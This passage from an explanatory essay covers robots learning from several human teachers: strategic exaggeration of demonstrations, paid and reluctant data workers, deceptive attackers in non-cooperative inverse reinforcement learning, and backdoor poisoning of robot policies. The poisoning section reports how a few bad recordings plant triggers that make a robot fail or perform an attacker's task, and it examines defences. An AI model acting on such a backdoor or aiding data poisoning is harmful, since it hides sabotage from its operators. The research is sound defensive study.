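| 20% | 100% | 60% | 40 points | 0 points |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 30 points | 10 points |

If both are honest, the robot settles on 40%. Dan can get exactly what he wants by cleaning only the kitchen all week. Ruth's best response is to not clean the kitchen at all, which brings the robot down to 50%. Neither can then do better by changing only their own demonstrations, because Ruth is already at 0% and Dan at 100%. Dan does better than if both had been honest only because his ideal was further from his end of the scale, which left him more room to exaggerate.

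Dan knows how to clean, and he doesn't want the robot to fail. If the robot were his alone, he would show it 60%. The shared-objective assumption fails here because the robot is meant to serve two people and Dan is demonstrating only for himself.

### The multi-principal assistance game

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extended the assistance game to this situation in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (July 2020), and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues developed the idea in a paper with the same main title that December. In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot acts for N people, called principals, each with a private reward function Rᵢ. Each person's score is their own Rᵢ, while the robot's score combines all of these functions. Both papers mostly use the sum, although a designer could instead choose the reward of whoever is worst off. With one person, the robot's score and the person's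 are the same, and the game is an ordinary assistance game.

When the robot learns from demonstrations, person i gives a demonstration τᵢ, and a rule g turns all the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. The robot is supposed to maximise R₁ + … + R_N, but person i chooses τᵢ to maximise

E[ Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N)) ]

The rule that Fickinger and colleagues study in most detail pools everyone's demonstrations and applies maximum entropy IRL. The robot then matches the average of the demonstrations' feature totals, much as it matched the average kitchen share. Let φ(τ) be the totals of a demonstration and φᵢ* the totals that person i would like the robot to have. The average equals φᵢ* if

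φ(τᵢ) = N · φᵢ* − (sum of the other people's totals)

If no demonstration has exactly these totals, the person's best response is the one that comes closest. For Dan the formula gives 2 · 60 − 20 = 100%. For Ruth, once Dan shows 100%, it gives 2 · 20 − 100 = −60%, so the closest she can demonstrate is 0%.

Each person has less influence in a larger group. If Dan had nine flatmates who all honestly showed 20%, he would need to show 10 · 60 − 9 · 20 = 420% to bring the robot's share to his ideal of 60%. Showing 100% would raise it only from 24% to 28%. He would still have a reason to exaggerate, and so would anyone else whose ideal differed from the average.

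### Gibbard's theorem

Fickinger and colleagues call a rule straightforward if everyone has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others show, so nobody gains by adjusting to what other people do. Averaging isn't straightforward, because Dan's best demonstration depends on Ruth's. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that nearly all rules for group decisions have the same weakness.

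In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's 1973 theorem to cases where the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them. A rule is straightforward if each person always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Without randomness, a straightforward rule must either let one person decide or limit the robot to two possible outcomes. Gibbard's 1978 theorem covers rules that use chance. Roughly, a straightforward rule of this kind must choose by lottery among rules that let one person pick from a menu and rules that allow only two outcomes.

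Supporting an outcome you like less can never help you when there are only two outcomes, but it can when there are three. Suppose Ruth, Dan and a third flatmate, Ines, vote on which room the robot should clean first, and the robot breaks ties at random. Dan values the kitchen at 0.5, the bathroom at 0.4 and the living room at 0.1. If Ines votes for the bathroom and Ruth for the living room, an honest vote for the kitchen produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to Dan on average. He does better by voting for the bathroom, which then wins and is worth 0.4 to him.

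A cleaning robot has far more than two ways to spend an hour, and few households would want one member's demonstrations to settle everything. But the theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences, and it assumes that people can lie without penalty. Researchers have tried to get around it by limiting the preferences people can have, by charging people for their influence, and by looking for rules that are too hard to manipulate in practice. In the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues set aside the first two approaches because, they argue, real reward functions often have several peaks, and because they don't consider payments between the robot and its users.

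### Working out the best misleading demonstration

Fickinger and colleagues prove that a program can find a teacher's best response to pooled maximum entropy IRL in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A robot that uses this rule is therefore not protected by the difficulty of computing a useful lie. The program doesn't have to check every possible demonstration, of which there are about 10²⁴ (4⁴⁰) for 40 steps on a grid with four possible moves.

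Their program works out how often the person should be in each place and make each move at each step, rather than searching through paths. With 30 cells, 4 moves and 40 steps, that takes 30 · 4 · 40 = 4,800 numbers. The feature totals are weighted sums of these numbers. The numbers also have to describe possible movement, so the person must leave a cell as often as they arrived there a step earlier. The task is then to bring the feature totals as close as possible to a target under linear constraints, which standard software can do quickly.

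The calculation assumes that the person knows what everyone else has demonstrated. The July paper also calls a very similar program a heuristic, because it aims at the right feature totals rather than directly at the robot's final behaviour. Neither limitation offers much protection, because Dan can see without a program that he should spend more time in the kitchen, and he only has to guess that Ruth wants less of it than he does.

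Fickinger and colleagues tried the method on a grid of 5 by 6 cells with three features. One simulated person was strategic and gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0, while the other was always honest. When the honest person valued only the first feature, which both of them liked, the strategic person also did best by being honest. When the honest person valued only the third feature, which was worthless to the strategic person, the program found a misleading demonstration that served the strategic person better. People who disagree may therefore have nothing to gain from lying if they want nearly the same thing.

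### Making dishonesty costly

The remedy in the December paper is to collect demonstrations that have consequences for the person giving them. If Dan cleans only the kitchen for a week, he has to live with a dirty bathroom. Person i now maximises

β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[ Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N)) ]

where β is how much the direct results of the demonstration matter to the person compared with what the robot does later. Fickinger and colleagues call a rule collegial if it relies on people earning enough of their reward through their own actions.

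In the cleaning example, suppose each person's loss is the distance between the average and their ideal. Moving a demonstration one point away from that ideal adds a penalty of β, but it moves the average by only half a point and so reduces their loss by at most ½. Honesty is therefore best once β reaches ½. With N people sharing the robot, a one-point exaggeration moves the average by only 1/N, so honesty is best once β reaches 1/N.

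The general result needs a much stricter condition because it covers every rule, including ones where a tiny change in one demonstration changes everything the robot does. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and a demonstration is a single action. A dishonest demonstration is worth at least 1 point less than the best one, so the person loses at least β by giving it. The robot's action can improve the person's reward by at most M. If β > M, the person can't gain from dishonesty under any rule.

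The paper defines M as the largest reward for one step. Over a task with T steps, the robot's behaviour could be worth up to T · M, so the same argument requires β > T · M. A person with two equally good demonstrations can still choose between them strategically, even though both are honest. When rewards aren't whole numbers, the threshold is M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best option and the next best. If the best option is worth 1 and the next 0.9, β has to exceed 10.

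Smaller values of β still reduce the number of people with something to gain. Fickinger and colleagues show this for votes like the one among the three flatmates, where each person's values for the three options add up to 1. A lie can help only if the other two split their votes between the voter's second and third choices. If voting has no consequences of its own, the lie pays whenever the second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of 1/3 of all possible preferences. If voters also have to live with whatever they vote for, and this matters to them as much as the group's decision (β = 1), the share falls to 1/9. Dan would then gain 0.07 by voting for the bathroom but lose 0.1 by getting the bathroom himself, so he would vote honestly. The same geometry gives the share for any β:

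manipulable share = 1 / (3 · (1 + 2β))

The July paper instead gives 1/9 as the size of the reduction, but the calculation supports the December figure.

In the December version of the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest once β exceeded 100, and the two people's combined reward from the robot rose significantly. This β is on a different scale from the one in the proof because the program weighs reward against a squared distance between feature totals.

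### Whether real demonstrations cost enough

β depends heavily on how long people use the robot. Fickinger and colleagues note in the July paper that the weight on the demonstrations rises with their number and falls with the number of times the robot acts. Suppose a week with a badly cleaned flat is equally unpleasant whether Dan or the robot did the cleaning. If Dan demonstrates for one week and the robot then works for a year, β is 1/52, or about 0.02. To reach ½, he and Ruth would each have to demonstrate for 26 weeks. In the three-way vote, a β of 1/52 reduces the share of people who could gain by lying only from 33% to 32%.

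The July paper also considers people who take turns choosing actions before the robot chooses one of its own. If the best option is worth 1 and the next-best is worth 0.9, each person needs more than 100 turns before the guarantee ensures that they are honest at least 90% of the time. Needing so many human actions for one robot action is impractical if the robot is meant to save people work.

The remedy also depends on how people feel about small departures from their ideal. If Dan's loss is the square of the distance, the first few points of exaggeration cost him almost nothing. Against an honest Ruth, his best exaggeration is

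20 / (2β + ½) points

With β = ½ he overstates his ideal by about 13 points, and with β = 10 by about 1. The exaggeration shrinks as β grows but never quite disappears. In the general result, this corresponds to a near-zero gap between the best option and the next best, which pushes the threshold for β towards infinity. An error of one percentage point in the kitchen hardly matters in practice, so the remedy can work well enough without meeting the condition in the proof.

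Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the messages people sent it. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. They sent extreme messages, much as Dan shows 100%, and sent a great many. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the problem "would not have occurred" if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because offensive messages would have had worse consequences for the senders.

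Work accounts would probably have discouraged most of the pranksters, but they would also give people a reason to censor themselves. In the model, the same reward function scores the demonstration and the robot's later behaviour, so the best demonstration shows what the person wants from the robot. Someone writing from a work account also wants to keep their job, so a chatbot trained on such messages would learn what people are willing to say in front of their employer. Work accounts would also do little about people who send thousands of mildly slanted messages, none of which would get the sender into trouble.

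Home demonstrations come closer to what the model requires. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people with no robotics training choose household tasks and teach them to a robot over several visits to a realistic home. They have more reason to care about the result than someone stacking blocks in a laboratory. But the study examines the difficulties these teachers face rather than disagreements between them, and several visits cover far less time than the years a household might keep its robot.

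Even honest demonstrations may not give the robot enough information. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it because each prefers an action worth 0.6 to them. A robot that sees only these favourites will pick one of them, for a total of 0.6.

Fickinger and colleagues propose a way to find such compromises. The robot lets people choose actions in turn, and carries out each person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People then work down their list from best to worst, because they want the best rewards soonest. An action gets 1 point for each person who picks it first, ½ for each who picks it second, and so on. The robot then chooses an action at random, half the time giving every action an equal chance and half the time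 weighting actions by their points. In the example, the robot chooses the compromise about 30% of the time, and the average total is 0.66, a small gain over 0.6. In the worst case, the best total exceeds the robot's average by a factor that grows roughly as √(m log m), where m is the number of actions.

### Deciding which teachers to learn from

A robot could also avoid the compromise by working out which teachers are relevant. Sometimes an apparent disagreement is only a difference in method. Ruth may start with the sink and Dan with the floor, although both want a clean kitchen. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) separates a shared goal from each demonstrator's own strategy. This helps only if the teachers share a goal, and Ruth and Dan disagree about how much time to spend on the kitchen.

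Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, allow the goals to conflict. Their program estimates the feature weights wᵢ behind each teacher's reward and the weights w behind the reward for the new task. It then looks for shares aᵢ, adding up to 1, that minimise the expected value of

‖w − (a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N)‖²

The program draws a smaller share of its demonstrations from teachers whose goals are uncertain, and it relies on demonstrations less as it gains experience of the task itself. In a simulated supply chain with a factory and six warehouses, the teachers' tasks differed in which delivery routes were cheap. The method did about as well as learning from the single most relevant teacher, without that teacher being identified in advance.

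Suppose a landlord has decided that the robot should spend 50% of its time on the kitchen. Ignoring uncertainty, Ruth's share is ¼ and Dan's ¾, since ¼ · 20 + ¾ · 60 = 50. If Dan shows 100% instead, the shares become ⅝ and ⅜, which still gives 50%. Dan gains nothing by exaggerating, because the landlord has already set the target. Gimelfarb and colleagues don't model strategic teachers, and their program needs observed rewards from both the demonstrations and the new task, so the rule for combining Ruth's and Dan's wishes has to come from somewhere else.

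If people don't have to share a robot, they can have different policies. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a few policies for many users, who rate short recordings as good or bad. Their program assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains that user's ratings, retrains the reward functions, and repeats both steps. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy ratings, this served users better than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each person. The method would suit Ruth and Dan if they lived apart, but they share a flat, so the robot still has to divide a single hour between the rooms.

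Telling the robot what everyone wants and leaving the decision to its policy doesn't help much either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built 312 simulated tasks to test whether current vision-language-action models follow personal preferences, such as keeping away from part of a table or picking up a mug by its handle. Models trained on demonstrations could learn individual preferences but still had difficulty when preferences conflicted.

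### Rules that make exaggeration useless

When preferences have a simple structure, Gibbard's theorem leaves more room for rules that don't reward dishonest demonstrations. Suppose Ines wants 30% for the kitchen, and the robot copies the median of the three demonstrations instead of the average. With honest demonstrations of 20%, 30% and 60%, it chooses 30%. If Dan shows 100% instead of his honest 60%, the median is still 30%, whereas the average would rise from 37% to 50%. Dan can move the median only by showing less than 30%, which moves it further from his ideal.

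This works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) traces the result to work by Duncan Black in 1948 and Hervé Moulin in 1980. But Dan might think the kitchen should either get a proper clean or be left entirely to him. His ideal is then 60%, his second choice is 0%, and he dislikes everything in between. By showing 0%, he lowers the median from 30% to 20%, which he prefers. Fickinger and colleagues rejected the restriction to single-peaked preferences because of preferences like Dan's.

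The median also has problems when the robot learns several things that depend on each other. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another, any rule can be manipulated if it accepts every consistent set of views, always gives a consistent answer, treats people equally, and doesn't favour one answer over another. The shares of time for three rooms constrain one another because they must add up to 100%.

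| | Kitchen | Bathroom | Living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Ines | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Dan, honest | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Medians, scaled up to 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Dan, exaggerating | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| New medians, scaled up to 100% | 43% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

If everyone reports honestly, the medians are 30%, 30% and 20%, which leaves a fifth of the robot's time unassigned. Scaling them up to total 100% fills the gap but lets Dan manipulate the result. By understating how much he cares about the bathroom, he gets more time for the kitchen, and the total distance between the result and his ideal falls from 45 points to 37.

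Most recent work on the problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs or behaviours and a program trains a model on their choices. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that with an existing method, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that person gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody. A strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, avoids this, but with k people it can guarantee at most 1/k of the highest possible total benefit to the group.

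Suppose ten people share a robot that has time to clean one place. Each person has a corner that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and the hall is worth 0.99 to everyone. Cleaning the hall gives a total of 9.9. If one person decides, the robot always cleans a corner, for a total of 1, even if that person is drawn by lot. A rule that can only ever choose between two places may well leave out the hall.

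Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each person's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across the medians consistent with the data. People can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, provided these cover the full range of possible policies. As the number of people and comparisons grows, the chosen policy approaches the best possible one. However, doubling the number of people requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep one part of the error bound constant.

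The method also assumes that the robot can set each feature independently of the others. A robot with one hour to clean three rooms can't do this, because more time in the kitchen means less elsewhere. The assumption therefore excludes the dependence between features that let Dan manipulate the three medians.

Payments are another way to get honest answers. The July paper mentions schemes in which anyone who changes the outcome pays for the harm this does to others. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers who give truthful feedback earn more influence or money over time. A company can reward its workers this way more easily than a household can reward its members, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

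Ruth and Dan could more simply have the robot follow Ruth's demonstration one week and Dan's the next. Dan then has no reason to show 100%, because he wants 60% and would get 100% in his own weeks without changing Ruth's. The long-run average is 40%, the same as under honest averaging. If each person's loss is the distance from their ideal, their average loss is also the same, at 20 points. If large departures bother them disproportionately, so that the loss is the squared distance, the average loss doubles from 400 to 800.

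Taking turns is closely related to a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random dictatorship is strategyproof when everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features. So is voting separately on each choice the system faces, if the vote counts only which side each person is on. Both rules make exaggeration useless by ignoring how strongly people feel, but a robot needs that information to maximise the sum of their interests.

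Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can make them much worse off overall. If nine people slightly prefer a scented cleaning spray and the tenth has asthma, a robot that follows the preference of one person picked at random each week will use the spray nine weeks out of ten on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the loss in total benefit, compared with the best option, has no upper limit. They also calculated the loss from real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas involving car accidents, and found that it was limited.

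A designer can protect the person with asthma by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. In the data on chatbot answers, this prevented the worst harms but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. To apply the minimum, though, the robot has to know what harms each person, and someone who merely dislikes the smell could claim to have asthma too.

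## Hired, reluctant and hostile teachers

Many robots now learn from people who will never own one and who record demonstrations because an employer pays or tells them to. Unlike flatmates who exaggerate, these teachers don't have to live with the robot they train.

### Who the paid teachers are

Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco company Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. According to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, he steers the arms with hand controllers, checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot and starts again, sometimes after moving the mug or rearranging the counter. Encord charges robot makers up to $1,000 for an hour of this data. Flores says that the repetition can be uncomfortable, but that the job takes more thought than people expect.

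Filming people's own hands is much cheaper. In the southern Indian city of Karur, Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory six days a week for $90 a month. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), she says she has had to wear a camera three times. She learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. Objectways, a data company in the same city, has its own staff film themselves chopping onions in a mock kitchen, or using hand-held claws to screw lids on and off bottles about 100 times. It also pays Americans to film their housework, because a robot that learned to grip steel plates from Indian footage could crush a ceramic one.

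Other workers know that they are training robots. In May the staffing company Instawork began paying market vendors in Bengaluru to wear a phone on a headband while they served customers. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, reports that recruiters told several vendors the robots might eventually do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor, said: "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now." Kava also reports that the rate started at 300 rupees (about $3) an hour and fell to about 200 within days, with no written contract. The vendors Kava interviewed said the cut came without warning, but Instawork says that everyone reviews the rate before accepting.

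China is recruiting on a larger scale. Rest of World reports that the online retailer JD.com and the city of Suqian plan to collect 10 million hours of robot training data in two years. JD.com eventually wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people to take part. In Shandong province, Gao Bo earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour filming herself doing housework for six hours a day. Nobody had paid her to cook and do laundry before, and she can look after her teenage son while she works. Local governments have also set up dozens of training centres. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes young people at one of them working in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons.

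### What the pay rewards

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to judge. A robot maker wants demonstrations that teach a robot well. Because it may not find out how good they are until months later, after training a policy on recordings from thousands of people, it pays for something it can count in the meantime.

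Suppose a company pays for each recording that passes a check. A careful recording takes 60 seconds and passes 95% of the time, and a hurried one takes 40 seconds and passes 90% of the time. An hour of careful work produces 57 paid recordings and an hour of hurried work produces 81, so hurrying raises the worker's pay by 42%. Careful workers would earn more only if the check rejected more than about 37% of the hurried recordings.

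None of the workers above is known to be paid this kind of piece rate. The vendors and Gao are paid by the hour, so they have no reason to hurry, but they earn more by keeping the camera running even when there is nothing worth filming. Gao cleans her flat over and over and it is now spotless, so much of her footage probably shows her cleaning a room that is already clean. Data companies that sell footage by the hour have little reason to object unless their customers do.

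Checks can distort the data too. Flores deletes the attempts in which he spills coffee, and counts more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds as bad data. Deleting attempts with mistakes also deletes any recoveries in them, yet Encord's head of robot learning expects data from operators like Flores to help robots correct their own mistakes.

Workers who are training their replacements may also have a reason to hold back, but it is a weak one for any individual. Someone who recorded six hours a day for two years would supply 4,380 hours, about 0.04% of what JD.com and Suqian want. Doing the job badly would not noticeably delay the robots, and it could cost the worker their pay. Large groups could make a difference by refusing together, as workers in two garment factories near Delhi did this spring.

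Managers had Indian factory workers wear head cameras made by the start-up Egolab.AI in return for a carton of mango drink. The Wire's *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back* draws on interviews with 20 of them. Some quietly stopped wearing the cameras, or kept taking them off and putting them back on to make the footage useless. A manager at one factory said that nobody wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift, and the recording ended after two weeks.

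Egolab also used the cameras to offer factory owners reports on how their staff spent the day. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* describes a sample report that puts idle time at 2.2 hours per worker and its cost at 33,000 rupees a day. Workers who know this have good reason to look busy, and a robot that copied them would learn whatever they did to appear so. Egolab told Scroll that it had obtained consent "in our own way", but workers at one of the factories said nobody had asked them.

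The reporting on the Delhi factories comes closest to showing that bad incentives spoil demonstrations, but it mainly shows that workers withheld footage. None of the reports compares recordings by willing and unwilling workers, or tests a robot trained on either. Resentful or hurried people plausibly demonstrate worse, but any estimate of how much worse would be a guess. Even a small effect could matter. In Cowling's experiment, the operator only paused before moving, and one of the policies trained on those recordings hardly ever started.

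### An opponent who hides the goal

Even the workers who spoiled their footage had no particular wish for a robot to do the wrong thing. A thief being watched by a guard does want the guard to learn the wrong lesson. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the assistance game to this kind of opponent. As in that game, only one side knows θ, which here describes what the attacker wants. At each step the two choose their actions a and d at the same time, and the state changes from s to s′. Then

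attacker's reward = R(s, a, d, s′; θ), defender's reward = −R(s, a, d, s′; θ)

This makes the game zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Neither side sees the rewards during play, so the defender can learn about θ only by watching what the attacker does. In principle, the defender's belief b changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here π is the probability that an attacker who wants θ takes action a. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets π by assuming that people pursue their goals directly. An attacker who expects this can choose π to mislead the defender. In the extreme case, the attacker acts the same way whatever the goal, so π does not depend on θ and the defender learns nothing about the goal.

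The defender doesn't know π, so it can't calculate the new belief. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a second game, in which the attacker chooses θ and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender tracks one bonus for each possible θ instead of a belief, and updates the bonuses using only the actions and states it observes. Zhang and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the defender's best strategy in this second game is also best in the original one.

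In their worked example, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery in each of two rounds. The thief always succeeds if they choose different buildings, and succeeds half the time if they choose the same one. The museum's valuables are worth 2/3 of a point to the thief and the gallery's 1/3, but the guard's records date from a time when these values were reversed.

- A guard who trusts the records protects the gallery twice. The thief robs the museum twice and earns 2 · 2/3 = 4/3.
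- A guard who ignores the records tosses a coin in the first round. The thief goes to the museum and earns ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 1/2 on average. Having seen this, the guard protects the museum in the second round, and the thief earns only 1/3. The total is 5/6.

Zhang and colleagues stop there, but a cleverer thief can beat the second guard. If the thief visits the gallery first, it earns only 1/4 of a point on average in the first round. The guard then concludes that the thief prefers the gallery and protects it, so the thief earns another 2/3 from the museum. The thief's total is 11/12, which is more than it earns by being straightforward.

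The guard should therefore follow the evidence most of the time but not always. Suppose that the guard considers both tastes equally likely at the start, and in the second round goes to the building the thief has just visited with probability r. A thief who prefers the museum then earns

- 1/2 + 2/3 − r/3 by going to the museum both times
- 1/4 + 1/3 + r/3 by visiting the gallery first

The two are equal when r = 7/8, and each then comes to 7/8 of a point. The table compares the three guards.

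| Guard | Thief goes straight to the museum | Thief visits the gallery first |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the old records | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Takes the first visit at face value | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Follows the first visit 7 times out of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The third guard does slightly worse than the second against a straightforward thief, but can't be fooled. Against a thief who plays as well as possible, no guard can keep the average below 7/8.

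Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated break-ins to computer networks. Each network was a random graph of 6 to 10 nodes, in which an attacker gained access to one node after another while the defender chose which routes to block. An attempt on an open route succeeded 80% of the time. The tests used 20 networks of each size and ten possible goals, each a different set of values for the nodes. On average, the attacker earned less against a defender who used the new method than against one who had inferred a goal from old attacks and stuck to it.

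This is good evidence that continuing to learn during the game helps, but little evidence about whether expecting deception does. The goal in the old data generally differed from the attacker's current one, so almost any defender who kept learning would have had an advantage. A better comparison would have been a defender who kept learning but took every move at face value, like the second guard. The method also needs a list of possible goals with their probabilities. Even the ten-node example had 64 states and 676 actions for each side, and a kitchen would have far more.

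The guard can learn something from the thief because the thief has to give something up to deceive. A thief who visits the gallery first loses a quarter of a point in the first round, and a thief can get the valuables only by going where they are. A person who uploads a false demonstration to a shared dataset gives up nothing comparable.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Data poisoning means inserting harmful examples into training data. Studies of poisoning in robots mostly concern backdoors, where the trained robot works normally until a cue chosen by the attacker appears. An attacker could plant a backdoor by contributing recordings to a public collection, by working for a company that gathers demonstrations, or by retraining a public model and sharing the result. The attacker controls the training itself only in the last case.

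Public collections are an obvious target because they accept recordings from strangers. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, cite a count of 481 datasets and 22,900 recordings in the community collection of LeRobot, an open robot-learning platform. They tested an attacker who can only add recordings. A low-cost robot arm had to put a Lego brick on a black square after training on 320 good recordings and up to three bad ones. They ran each version of the policy 30 times without the cue and 90 times with it.

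| Bad recordings added | Success without the cue | Success with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three bad recordings, the cue made the arm go to a fixed pose and stay there. With one, the arm still moved roughly towards the brick but too imprecisely to finish the task. The cue nearly halved success even for a robot with no bad training data (top row), because it made the instruction unfamiliar enough to disrupt the policy. The single bad recording therefore accounts for a drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, not from 50%.

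Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues did this in simulation with 5 bad demonstrations out of 500. One policy did the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials when a cue was present, and its own task in 95.2% of trials when the cue was absent. Across four vision-language-action models and four sets of tasks, also with 1% bad data, the robot did the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average.

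A repeat of the experiment on a real arm used four tasks, with 200 good demonstrations and 2 bad ones for each. Without the cue, the poisoned policy succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a clean policy. With the cue, the poisoned policy failed at the intended task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46. The attack works outside simulation, though less reliably. Its success rate ranged from 40% to 70% depending on the task.

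The attack is harder than the figure of 5 in 500 suggests, because Huang and colleagues also controlled how the model was trained. Two earlier methods, which train on good and bad demonstrations together in the ordinary way, achieved the attacker's task at most 15.5% of the time on average with the same share of bad data. But they made the robot fail at its own task in roughly 80% of trials when the cue was present. Somebody who can only contribute recordings may therefore find it much easier to make a robot fail than to control it.

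More bad data narrows the gap. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used one of those two earlier methods with 4% bad data. The robot carried out the attacker's task in 58.4% of simulated trials, averaged over three models, and in 50% of trials on a real arm. The average for OpenVLA, one of the three models, was 75%, whereas Huang and colleagues got 10.6% with the same model and method but 1% bad data. The attackers' tasks also differed, so the amount of bad data may not explain the whole difference.

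It isn't yet clear whether the harm from bad recordings depends on their number or their share of the total. If the share matters, an attacker aiming for 1% of the LeRobot collection would need about 230 recordings. If the number matters, a handful might be enough however large the collection grows. Bühler and Schutera point to research in which 250 bad samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes, but nobody has shown the same for robots.

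### Defences and their limits

One defence is to record where each demonstration came from. Bühler and Schutera propose making provenance a leading concern for open robotics, but they don't test the idea. With such records, an engineer who finds one bad recording can remove everything else from the same source. The records could also help workers who want their data deleted. Instawork says contributors can ask it to do this, which is possible only if it knows whose data is whose, but none of the vendors Kava spoke to had heard of this option.

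Provenance records can't show whether an unfamiliar contributor is honest, and they can be used against the people in them. At one Delhi factory, according to Scroll, the camera team wrote down each device's serial number next to the worker's ID. These records would help trace a bad recording, but they would equally help a manager find out which workers had been chatting.

Demonstrations can be screened without knowing their source. Suppose a program detects 90% of bad recordings and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In a collection of 22,900 recordings, 1% of them bad, it would catch about 206 of the 229 bad recordings and also flag about 450 good ones. A person could review all the flagged recordings in a few days. The 23 bad recordings left would be only 0.1% of the collection, a smaller share than any of these studies tried. But if the number of bad recordings matters rather than their share,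 23 is far more than the three that disabled Bühler and Schutera's robot.

The program's 90% is also optimistic for a careful attacker, because checks like those of Ye and colleagues would miss a smooth recording of the wrong task. A better check would compare what the robot did with what the instruction asked for. Bühler and Schutera suggest looking for unusual movements in the training data, but don't say how few bad recordings an auditor could detect.

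Testing the robot before use helps even less against a backdoor. Both poisoned real robots performed about as well as clean ones in ordinary tests, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed them. A tester could add random objects and odd phrases to try to find the cue. However, Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned robot also did much worse when its instruction contained something unfamiliar, so failing such a test wouldn't prove that anybody had tampered with the data.

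An engineer who suspects a backdoor can try to weaken it. Huang and colleagues retrained one poisoned model on good demonstrations and, separately, slightly degraded its camera images. The table gives results from 500 simulated trials of each kind.

| Treatment | Attacker's task, with the cue | Own task, without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps of retraining | 77.4% | 94.6% |
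| 5,000 steps of retraining | 73.4% | 90.2% |
| Compressed images | 75.2% | 92.4% |
| Blurred images | 72.6% | 91.0% |

No treatment reduced the attack's success by as much as a fifth. The robot also became worse at its own job, so part of the reduction may come from worse performance overall. The treatments were simple and tested on only one model, so better ones may exist. Starting again from a model and data with a known history would be safer, if the engineer has them.

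The remaining defence is to limit what the robot may do, whatever its policy outputs. A separate controller can cap its speed and force, keep it out of certain areas, or require a person's permission for some actions. These limits work even if nobody finds the bad recordings, and they protect equally against hostile contributors, tired operators and honest errors in the data.

Limits can reduce the harm, but they can't make the robot do the right task. In Huang and colleagues' real-robot trials, the attacker's task was to put a cup on a plate, which no sensible limit on speed or force would prevent. Li and colleagues had a robot arm put fried chicken in a rubbish bin. A household robot could be required to ask before throwing anything away, but someone would then have to answer every time it cleared the table.

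## Testing the robot and comparing it with robots that had no demonstrations

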